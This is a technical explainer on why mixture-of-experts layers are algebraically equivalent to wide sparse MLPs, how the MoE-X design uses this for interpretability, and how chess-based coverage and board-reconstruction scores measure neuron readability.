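# Recasting mixture-of-experts layers as wide sparse MLPs for interpretability

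## Background: hard-to-read neurons, sparse autoencoders and mixtures of experts

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. The neuron is the natural place to start in a language model, but most neurons are hard to interpret because a single one tends to respond to several unrelated things. One remedy is to change the architecture so that training produces clearer neurons. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) does this with MoE-X, a model built from mixtures of experts, a kind of layer that language models already use to save computation. The design starts from the fact that a mixture-of-experts layer is algebraically equivalent to one very wide layer of neurons, most of which are inactive at any given moment.

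### The MLP layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, word pieces or single characters) and passes one vector per token through a stack of blocks. Each block has two components, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention carries information between tokens. The MLP layer works on each token's vector separately and adds its output to that vector. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that MLP layers transform features and often retrieve facts.

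Bias terms aside, the layer computes

$$y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, with $d$ entries. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns it into a longer list of $D$ numbers, the activation function $\sigma$ changes each number separately, and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ maps the result back to $d$ entries. A small model might have $d = 512$ and $D = 2{,}048$. Each of the $D$ numbers that $\sigma$ outputs is a hidden neuron.

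Row $i$ of the encoder holds the pattern for neuron $i$, and its product with $x$ is a number $h_i$ that is large when $x$ fits the pattern. The activation $z_i = \sigma(h_i)$ scales column $i$ of the decoder, and the layer's output is the sum of the scaled columns. A neuron whose activation is exactly zero adds nothing to the output, so an explanation of what the layer did with this token can leave it out. The number of neurons with non-zero activations is the L0 norm of the hidden layer, and a lower L0 norm means higher activation sparsity.

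The activation function determines whether a neuron's output can be exactly zero. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(h) = \max(0, h)$. GELU multiplies the number by a probability: $\text{GELU}(h) = h\,\Phi(h)$, where $\Phi(h)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $h$. The two nearly agree for large positive inputs. For negative inputs, GELU gives a small negative number, about −0.159 at $h = -1$ and −0.004 at $h = -3$. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) explains that GELU stays below zero for every negative input and reaches zero only in the limit. Practically every neuron in a GELU layer therefore contributes at least a little to every token.

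The original transformer used ReLU. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 switched to GELU, which then became the standard choice, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). The switch greatly reduced sparsity. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of hidden activations that were zero in open models of the time. It was 96 to 97% in the OPT family, which uses ReLU, 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses SiLU, a close relative of GELU.

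Mirzadeh and colleagues also put ReLU into the finished models and trained them a little further. Falcon rose to 94% zeros, while its average accuracy over nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. Llama reached only 62% zeros and lost about as much accuracy. They attributed part of the loss to the short retraining, and when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with each activation function, performance was very similar. They wanted the zeros for speed, since a computer can skip them. For interpretability, the result means that a designer can get exact zeros with little loss of performance, at least at that scale.

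### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages concepts to align with individual neurons. A neuron that responds to only one concept is monosemantic, but such neurons are the exception in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical polysemantic neuron, which may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, calling a neuron polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour with respect to both.

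The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. It has two dimensions and three concepts, each either absent or present with some positive strength. The concepts are assigned directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Taking the dot product of the stored vector with a concept's direction and applying ReLU gives a reading of that concept's strength. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which match the concepts' strengths exactly.

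When two concepts are present at equal strength, each reads back at half its value, and when all three are, they cancel out as if none were present. The arrangement is still useful as long as concepts rarely occur together. But it makes the coordinates harder for a person to interpret, because the first now responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them.

Networks do learn such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Language is full of rare concepts, so the pressure to store more features than there are dimensions ought to be strong in a language model too.

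Barez and colleagues stress that that step from toy networks to large ones is still a hypothesis, and superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Two concepts can have perpendicular directions in a two-neuron layer, but if those directions lie at 45° to the neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Adding neurons therefore removes the need to share them, but does not by itself put one concept on each neuron. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a ReLU on the hidden layer led many neurons to represent a single feature each, provided the features were not too rare.

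### Sparse autoencoders

The standard response to polysemantic neurons leaves the model as it is and looks for better units inside it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train after the model is finished. It takes an activation vector $a$ from one chosen place in the model, re-expresses it as a much longer list $s$ in which few entries are non-zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list:

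$$s = \text{ReLU}(Ua + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Vs + c$$

The entries of $s$ are the SAE's features, and each column of $V$ is the direction that one feature stands for. Training adjusts $U$, $V$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|s\|_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second term sums the absolute values of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. (Counting the non-zero activations would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so it is unsuitable for gradient descent.) To interpret a feature, researchers or a language model collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what those texts have in common. Many of these features are much closer to single concepts than the model's neurons are.

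Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power and storage, partly because each SAE covers only one place in one model. For Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For its successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, many times more than the largest of those models has. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

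An SAE is also only an approximation. The rebuilt vector $\hat{a}$ differs from $a$, and the difference can contain information the model uses. Some of the error comes from the training objective, because the penalty on size makes features too weak even where their directions are right. Newer variants avoid this by selecting the active features in other ways. It is unclear whether more training or more features would remove the rest of the error. Shi and colleagues report a curve that other researchers fitted to SAEs of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Extrapolated to unlimited size, the curve still leaves about 19% of the variance in the activations unexplained. This extrapolation is weak evidence about the limit, but it agrees with the general experience that replacing $a$ with $\hat{a}$ makes the model's predictions worse.

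The list of features also varies between training runs. Barez and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A feature can also have unexpected gaps. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead.

### Mixtures of experts

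A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP layer of a transformer block with $M$ smaller or equal-sized MLPs side by side, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A router makes the choice. In the standard design it multiplies the token's vector by a small learned matrix $W_g$ to get one score per expert, keeps the $k$ highest scores, and converts those into positive weights that sum to one:

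$$\omega = \text{Softmax}(\text{TopK}(W_g x)), \qquad y = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j\, f_j(x)$$

The weight $\omega_j$ is the gate of expert $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is that expert's output. Experts outside the top $k$ have a gate of zero, so the computer doesn't have to run them.

A mixture-of-experts layer stores more parameters than it uses to process any one token. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and in a dense model they are all the parameters. Suppose a layer has eight experts, each with $d = 512$ and $D = 2{,}048$, and the router picks two. Each expert has about 2.1 million weights, so the layer stores 16.8 million expert weights but uses 4.2 million per token. The router adds 4,096 to both counts.

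MoE-X also uses two of eight experts. Its smaller language version is labeled 8×124M, after the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, and has 180 million active parameters. The 8 refers only to the experts in the MLP layers, and the model has a single copy of attention and everything else. If one additional expert per layer explains the increase from 124 to 180 million, the whole model has a little over 500 million parameters.

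### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be readable

Elhage and colleagues laid out the strategic choice in 2022, before SAEs were in wide use on language models. One can take a model with superposition and work out afterwards which directions carry its concepts, or one can create a model without superposition in the first place. (They also allowed for hybrids, in which a changed architecture makes the later analysis easier.)

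Applying a sparse autoencoder (SAE) after training has the large advantage that it cannot damage the model. But it also means that the model was not trained to be legible, and that the analyst has to guess how many concepts there are to find. The resulting "virtual" neurons are one step removed from the parts of the model that do the computing. Yang and colleagues similarly object that SAEs take a lot of compute, need further analysis after training, and often miss some of the model's features.

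A model built to be readable has no reconstruction error, because the units one inspects are the ones the model computes with, though it may perform worse. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising hidden activations, but the networks then made larger errors, because superposition lets a network represent more with the same number of neurons.

Attempts to make real language models interpretable have met other obstacles. Barez and colleagues recount how the softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes neurons compete, produced more readable neurons. But the faint activations of the suppressed neurons still carried a mixture of concepts, and a later normalisation step amplified them again. Transformers in which most weights are zero have yielded clean, small circuits, but they take far more computation to train and remain hard to keep interpretable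 beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Elhage and colleagues argued that the real limit on a model is computation, and that the number of neurons matters only because every neuron in a dense model uses computation on every token. Neurons for German, for example, don't need to run on French text. A mixture of experts runs only some of its neurons on each token, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, which puts less pressure on each neuron to represent several concepts. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected such models to show less superposition. Four years later, Shi and colleagues surveyed the literature and found no direct test of that prediction.

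Yang and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the National University of Singapore, tried to turn the idea into a working design called MoE-X. They released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the 42nd International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In their view, an ordinary mixture of experts falls short in two ways: the neurons inside each chosen expert are still nearly all active, and the router learns to pick experts for performance alone. To address the first problem, they used ReLU in the experts, so that most of the neurons are exactly zero. To address the second, they designed a router that sends each token to the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. They tested MoE-X on chess games and ordinary text. They say it performs comparably to dense models, achieves a better perplexity than GPT-2 (perplexity measures how badly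 a model predicts text, so lower is better), and offers interpretability "surpassing even sparse autoencoder (SAE)-based approaches".

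## Rewriting a mixture-of-experts layer as one wide MLP

The equivalence behind MoE-X is exact and takes a few lines of algebra. It starts from the gate-weighted sum of the experts' outputs, $y = \sum_j \omega_j f_j(x)$. Writing $z^{(j)} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)} x)$ for the $D$ hidden neurons of expert $j$ gives

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)} z^{(j)}$$

The gate $\omega_j$ is a single number, and it makes no difference whether one multiplies by a number before or after applying a matrix. So the gate can move inside and attach to the neurons:

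$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{M} W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)} \left(\omega_j z^{(j)}\right)$$

The rest is bookkeeping. Put the $M$ decoders side by side to make one matrix with $d$ rows and $M \times D$ columns, and stack the gated activations into one vector of length $M \times D$:

$$W_{\text{dec}} = \left[\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(1)} \;\cdots\; W_{\text{dec}}^{(M)}\right], \qquad z = \left(\omega_1 z^{(1)}, \ldots, \omega_M z^{(M)}\right)$$

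Multiplying the two means multiplying each decoder by its own stretch of the vector and adding up the results, which is the sum in the previous line. Hence

$$y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

The vector $z$ is the wide code. In the chess model that Yang and colleagues trained, the layer's input and output have 512 entries each, and its eight experts of 2,048 neurons each give a wide code of 16,384 entries. The computer runs the two chosen experts as usual, without building the wide layer. The wide code records their activity, with zeros for the six experts that did not run.

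The derivation holds however $z^{(j)}$ is computed, so it also covers the experts in most current models, which multiply two projections of the input together. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) splits such experts into single neurons in the same way. If the experts have output biases, these add a term $\sum_j \omega_j b_j$, which one can absorb by giving each expert an extra neuron that always equals one.

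### A worked example

In this example, a token has $x = (1, 2)$, and the layer has three experts, A, B and C, with two ReLU neurons each. The router assigns the experts gates of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, respectively.

| Neuron | Encoder row | Row times $x$ | After ReLU | Gate | Entry in wide code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A2 | (0, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
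| B2 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C1 | (1, 0) | not computed | – | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | (0, 1) | not computed | – | 0 | 0 |

The wide code is (0.7, 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0). To check the identity, let A's decoder columns be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B's be (0, 1) and (1, 1). Expert A outputs (1, 0), and expert B outputs 3 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 4). Their gated sum is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 4) = (1, 1.2). The wide code gives the same output, 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 1) = (1, 1.2).

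Three of the six entries in the wide code are zero, but not all for the same reason, and the code does not show which reason applies. A2 is zero because its own input was negative, so an analyst can learn something about the token from it. C1 is zero because the router did not select expert C. Its encoder row is the same as A1's, so its activation would have been 1 if expert C had run.

With GELU instead of ReLU, A2's entry becomes about −0.03. All four neurons in the chosen experts are then active, so the only remaining zeros come from routing.

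### Why the identity is not evidence of readability

The identity holds for any activation function and any router, even in an untrained network with random weights, so it gives no reason to expect readable neurons. The argument for MoE-X also depends on an empirical premise, that wide layers with few active neurons tend to have more readable neurons. Yang and colleagues tested that premise on chess models with ordinary MLP layers. Applying their result to a mixture of experts assumes that the remaining differences between an ordinary wide layer and a gated one do not matter much.

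One difference between the wide layer and an ordinary MLP is the gate. A neuron in an ordinary MLP depends on the token only through the product of the token's vector with the neuron's encoder row, so two tokens with the same product get the same activation. In the wide layer, they can get different activations because the gate depends on the whole vector. For example, if $x$ changes from (1, 2) to (1, 3), A1's input is still 1, because its row has a zero in the second coordinate. But if the router lowers A's gate to 0.4, A1's entry drops to 0.4, and if the router stops choosing A, the entry drops to zero. With ReLU, the gate can be moved inside the activation function, since $\omega\,\text{ReLU}(h) = \text{ReLU}(\omega h)$ for any gate that is not negative. The wide neuron then looks like an ordinary one whose encoder row changes length from token to token.

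The router also introduces jumps in the layer's output. When two experts are almost tied for the last place in the top $k$, a tiny change in $x$ can replace one with the other, and the new expert's gate is well above zero as soon as it is selected. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, called these discontinuities "theoretically scary", though they had not found them to be a problem in practice. Ordinary ReLU and GELU layers are continuous, so no ordinary MLP, however wide, can reproduce these jumps exactly.

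A full description of a wide neuron therefore has to include the router. Yang and colleagues list a neuron in expert 2 of their small language model that responds to times of day, such as "evening". It can respond only to tokens that the router sends to expert 2. If the router sends some mentions of the evening elsewhere, another expert may need its own neuron to detect them.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that each expert in two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, mostly serves a collection of unrelated topics, so the gate can't be described simply by giving each expert one subject. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one cluster, and a random assignment would spread them over about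 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, which suggests that experts do have some thematic coherence. Both models have routers of the usual kind, trained for performance, so the numbers may not carry over to MoE-X.

Yang and colleagues calculate their chess interpretability scores from the gated entries in the wide code, not from the raw activations inside each expert. This is sensible because the decoder multiplies the gated entries, but it means that a neuron's score partly reflects the router. A neuron whose encoder row fits two unrelated concepts will look monosemantic if the router never sends its expert any tokens with one of them. The neuron really is easier to interpret in that case, since it has no effect on tokens it never receives. But this depends on the router as well as the neuron, so the description may fail if the router behaves differently on new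 text.

### Zeros that come in blocks

Routing to two of eight experts sets 12,288 of the chess model's 16,384 entries to zero. These zeros come in blocks of 2,048, one for each unused expert. Since there are only 28 ways to choose two experts out of eight, routing alone can't produce more patterns of zeros than that, which is far too few to separate the concepts in a chess game, let alone in English.

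Any finer distinction has to come from the neurons inside the chosen experts, and the routing allows all 4,096 of them to be active. Yang and colleagues counted about 4,091 non-zero neurons per token with GELU experts and about 166 with ReLU experts. Their dense comparison model has a hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. So a GELU mixture is sparse relative to its own width, but a person explaining one token has about as many active neurons to consider as in the dense model.

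Many of those activations may be very small. Cheng and colleagues ranked the neurons inside the chosen experts of three existing models by activation size and removed the weakest without retraining. Removing up to 60% barely affected task performance, which dropped sharply only after more than 90% were removed. This is nearly as good as exact sparsity for saving computation, but it is less reassuring for explaining a model, because small activations can still matter, as they did with the softmax linear unit.

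### Overlapping directions and repeated neurons

The wide code has 16,384 entries, but the layer's output still has 512. Each neuron contributes along its own decoder column, and at most 512 columns can be mutually perpendicular in a space of 512 dimensions. A single expert already has 2,048. Later layers receive only $y$, not $z$, so even if every wide neuron stood for one concept, concepts would still share dimensions in $y$. Giving experts separate output coordinates would reduce the overlap between them, but a standard mixture of experts doesn't do this.

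Experiments on toy networks suggest that routing does help with another kind of interference. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared superposition in small dense and mixture-of-experts networks trained to compress 20 features and recover them. The dense network had six hidden dimensions. The mixture had three experts with two dimensions each and ran one expert at a time. The dense network represented ten features, any of which could interfere with each other. The mixture represented eight, and only features within the same expert could interfere. In larger versions, splitting the same total capacity among more experts reduced superposition. The dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, though mixtures with many experts came close.

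This is hard to apply to MoE-X for two reasons. First, the toy networks had a separate output coordinate for each feature, so experts did not have to share a crowded output space. Second, Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", and they say explicitly that they did not try to align features with individual neurons. Readers of the wide code need that alignment.

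The figure of 16,384 neurons may also overstate how many different things the layer can detect. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divided an SAE into experts and had a router send each activation vector to one of them. In their SAEs, 5 to 10% of the decoder directions had a near-duplicate, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while an undivided SAE of the same width had none. This is probably because several experts need the features common to many kinds of text, and each has to learn its own copy. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes the duplication to weak specialisation and proposes running at least two experts at a time to reduce it.

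The same pressure exists in a language model's experts, as with C1 and A1 in the worked example. MoE-X also starts from the weights of a trained dense model. In this method, every expert usually begins as a copy of the same MLP, so each neuron has a duplicate in every other expert until training makes them differ.

### Where the idea came from

Others had used the same algebra before, mainly to save computation. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues remarked that a mixture whose experts have one hidden layer resembles a single layer with whole blocks of neurons switched off. Their experts had thousands of ReLU neurons each, so ReLU experts also predate MoE-X.

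In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) did the reverse, splitting trained dense layers into experts. They tried this after noticing how few neurons were active at a time, and worked mostly with T5, a family of language models that use ReLU. In the 700-million-parameter T5, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons.

Their best method runs training examples through the model and measures how strongly each pair of neurons fires together. A graph-partitioning algorithm then groups neurons that tend to fire together into experts of 32 neurons each. A small network, the router, learns to predict the total activation in each expert, and the model runs only the experts with the highest predictions. Reordering neurons doesn't change a layer's output, so running every expert reproduces the original exactly. Errors arise only when the router skips an expert that contains active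 neurons.

The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10 to 30% of their MLP parameters. Performance depended on how the neurons were grouped. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, the 700-million-parameter model scored 81.3% before conversion. Using a fifth of its neurons, it scored 79.0% with neurons grouped by joint activity and 75.0% with random groups. Before converting BERT, Zhang and colleagues had to replace its GELU activation function with ReLU and retrain it briefly, because GELU produces no exact zeros.

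Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, wrote out the identity that Yang and colleagues later cited. They treat an MLP layer as a memory in which each neuron is a cell. The neuron's encoder row is a key to compare with the token, and its decoder column is the value to retrieve. A mixture of experts is then one large memory divided into blocks, and all the cells in a block share a gate. In this view, the size of an expert is a setting that can be as small as one neuron.

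Liu and colleagues varied the block size and the way blocks were chosen in a 24-layer model, replacing four of its MLP layers with memories 16 times as large. The dense model had an average perplexity of 16.96 on text from outside the training sources. When blocks were chosen at random for each type of token, perplexity was 15.75 with blocks of 4,096 neurons and 15.35 with blocks of one neuron. When the model instead chose the blocks with the highest average activation, the same reduction in block size lowered perplexity from 15.56 to 14.69, though this method took over 50% more training computation than the dense model. Liu and colleagues argue that small blocks help because they allow more combinations of neurons. Half of one expert can work with half of another, which is impossible when each expert must be used whole.

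Liu and colleagues' lower-compute router, Avg-K, averages the encoder rows in each block, multiplies the average by the token's vector and picks the blocks with the highest results. With blocks of 64 neurons it reached a perplexity of 14.80, against 16.45 for the Switch Transformer, a standard mixture of experts with blocks of 4,096. MoE-X's router computes the same average but favours experts where it is low, because a low average input suggests that few neurons will be active. MoEfication, like Avg-K, favours the most active experts, because it has to imitate an existing layer and must not miss that layer's active neurons. MoE-X trains its experts together with its router, so it has no existing layer to match, but Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether choosing the least active experts makes predictions worse.

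Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, derived the identity neuron by neuron, with the gate multiplying each neuron's contribution. In a dense ReLU model with 47 million parameters, they also found that fewer than 200 of the 2,053 neurons in each layer were active on average. This shows that a dense layer's activations can be sparse without any experts, so the benefit of routing is that it allows a wider layer with little extra computation.

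In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) reported that sparse mixtures of experts approximate the MLP layers of trained dense models well, provided the inputs are real activations and not Gaussian noise. If so, even dense models with hard-to-read neurons contain something like experts, which is another reason not to assume that a mixture structure makes neurons readable.

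Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation resembles Liu and colleagues' and say that they emphasize interpretability instead of efficiency. Their contribution was to treat the wide code as the thing to explain, and to redesign the experts and the router so that fewer of the code's entries are non-zero.

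## Measuring interpretability on chess, and choosing width and sparsity

MoE-X is based on the premise that neurons are easier to interpret in wide layers where few are active. Testing this requires a way to score how interpretable a layer is. This is hard with ordinary text, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model should represent or a reliable way to tell when each is present. A post about the chess metrics, *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, gives the example of "lead", which can be a chemical element or a verb, so searching for the word does not show whether a text is about the metal.

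Chess largely avoids both problems. The moves of a game determine the position of every piece, so a short program can replay the game and check at any point whether a white knight is on f3. Researchers can then compare each neuron's activity with the true board.

### Models trained on game transcripts

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) developed the two scores that Yang and colleagues later used, originally to compare SAEs, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They worked with an eight-layer transformer with 512-entry token vectors, trained from scratch on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site. The model reads a game as a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and predicts how it continues. It never receives a picture of the board or the rules, yet it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be difficult without some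 internal record of where the pieces are.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on correct answers to read one fact from a model's activations. Probes applied after the sixth layer recover the positions of the pieces almost perfectly, which confirms that the record exists. It is still an open question whether single neurons or features also correspond to such facts.

A board-state property is a function that maps a position to 1 if some fact holds and to 0 otherwise. The main set has one property for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece (six types in two colours), which makes 768 properties. Thirty-two of them can never hold, because pawns never stand on the first or last rank. Karvonen and colleagues also defined properties that matter for strategy, such as whether the player to move is in check, but Yang and colleagues describe only the 768 properties about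 pieces.

The scores depend on where in the text the activations are read. The chess model represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than as white and black. For example, one SAE feature responds to a knight on e7 when White is to move and to a knight on e2 when Black is to move. Mixing the two cases would make it look like a detector of two unrelated squares. Karvonen and colleagues therefore read activations only at the full stop after a move number, where White is always about to move. This also avoids reading in the middle of a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3", where the correct board is unclear.

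### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both scores begin by turning each neuron or feature into a yes-or-no detector. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $f_i^{\max}$ is its largest activation in the data, then the detector is on when

$$f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}$$

Here $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Karvonen and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and usually got the best results with 0, 0.1 or 0.2. At all of these thresholds, a GELU neuron's small negative activations count as "off", like a ReLU neuron's zeros, so a ReLU layer scores better only if its positive activations match the board better.

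Two numbers describe how well a detector matches a property. Precision is the share of the positions where the detector is on that have the property. Recall is the share of the positions with the property where the detector is on. The F1 score combines them, and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a neuron fires on 50 positions, and 40 of them have a white knight on f3. In the whole data set, 80 positions have a white knight there. Precision is 40/50 = 0.8, recall is 40/80 = 0.5, and F1 is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62.

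Coverage takes the best F1 score that any neuron achieves for each property, and averages these scores over the set $G$ of all properties:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\; \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\; F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

A coverage of 1 means that every property has a neuron that detects it perfectly. (The formula allows a different threshold for each property, while the accompanying description suggests a single threshold for all of them. Anyone reimplementing the score has to choose.)

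Board reconstruction measures how much of the board one can recover from all the neurons together. A neuron counts as a detector for a property if its precision is at least 0.95 on a first set of 1,000 games. On another 1,000 games, the method predicts that the property holds whenever at least one of its detectors is on. The F1 score compares the predicted pieces on each board with the real ones, ignoring empty squares, and board reconstruction is the average over all test positions. For example, if a board has 20 pieces and the neurons predict 18, of which 16 are right, its F1 score is 2 × 16/(18 + 20), or 0.84. Karvonen and colleagues' formula also takes the best threshold for each test board, which makes the score somewhat generous. The version in Yang and colleagues' appendix leaves this step out.

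The neuron in the first example could set the coverage score for its property, but it would not count towards reconstruction because its precision of 0.8 is below 0.95. Conversely, suppose eight neurons each fire on ten positions, all with a white knight on f3, and no two fire on the same position. Each has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.125, so the best F1 score is 0.22 and coverage is poor. Together they identify the knight in all 80 positions, so the reconstruction score for this property is perfect.

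Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction was much higher than coverage in their SAEs, which they attribute to the many features that detect a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature has high precision for both pieces but low recall for either. A layer can therefore reconstruct the board well even if hardly any of its neurons represents a single piece on a single square. Coverage is closer to what most people mean by a monosemantic neuron.

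### Reference points

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs on the chess model's activations after the sixth layer. They compared the best scores with those of linear probes and of SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best SAEs, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

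The gap between the first two rows shows that the scores mostly depend on what the model has learned. The probes show that the SAEs miss information present in the activations. Probes are trained on the correct answers, so their scores are better treated as an upper limit than as a target for neurons. An appendix to the same paper lists lower best SAE scores, 0.41 and 0.67, for what appears to be the same measurement, so the values in the table are not precise benchmarks for other models.

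The untrained model's low scores also make sense mathematically. A neuron that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency $p$, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$. A board has at most 32 pieces, so the 768 properties hold on average in at most 1 in 24 positions. Always-on neurons would therefore give a coverage of at most 0.08.

For common properties, the floor is much higher. Coverage for "the player to move can give check" is 0.54 in the trained model and 0.52 in the untrained one, so a score above 0.5 is almost no evidence that the trained model has learned that property. This problem affects the average over the 768 piece properties less because most of them are rare.

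### Weaknesses of the scores

Coverage uses only the best detector for each property, so it is a poor measure of how interpretable a typical neuron is. If a wide code of 16,384 neurons contained one perfect detector for each of the 768 properties, coverage would be 1 even if the other 15,616 neurons were highly polysemantic. The same neuron could also be the best detector for two properties. For example, after White castles kingside, the king is on g1 and the rook is on f1, and one neuron may detect both reasonably well.

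Choosing the best neuron for each property also favours wide layers, because they have more neurons to choose from. Suppose the F1 scores of different neurons for one property were independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 2,048 neurons would average about 0.27, and the best of 8,192 about 0.29, although the wider layer's neurons are no better. This effect is small, but it would be larger if unusually high scores were more common than in a normal distribution. Coverage has no safeguard against such lucky scores, whereas reconstruction uses a separate test set, which exposes neurons that reached high precision by luck.

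Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 features scored higher than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and of how well the model performs with the reconstructed activations. They took this as evidence that their scores reflect real improvements. That may be right, but the larger SAEs have more candidate features, which would also raise the scores.

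Comparison with the untrained model does not show how much of the score comes from selection, because that model's activations contain little information about the board. A better control would keep the trained model and use random directions as detectors. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on language models, in which other researchers froze part of each SAE at its random starting values or barely let it change. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a test of how well the best single feature identifies a named concept, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. A similar control on chess would show how much of a wide layer's coverage depends on what its neurons have learned.

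#### Pieces on their starting squares

Every game starts with all 32 pieces in the same position, and most are still on their starting squares a few moves later, so you can infer a lot about the board from the move number alone. A neuron that only detects the start of a transcript can therefore predict where many pieces are with high precision.

Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect with an SAE on the model's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Board reconstruction fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when they stopped counting pieces on their starting squares, while the linear probes only fell from 0.99 to 0.98. Their main results exclude these pieces.

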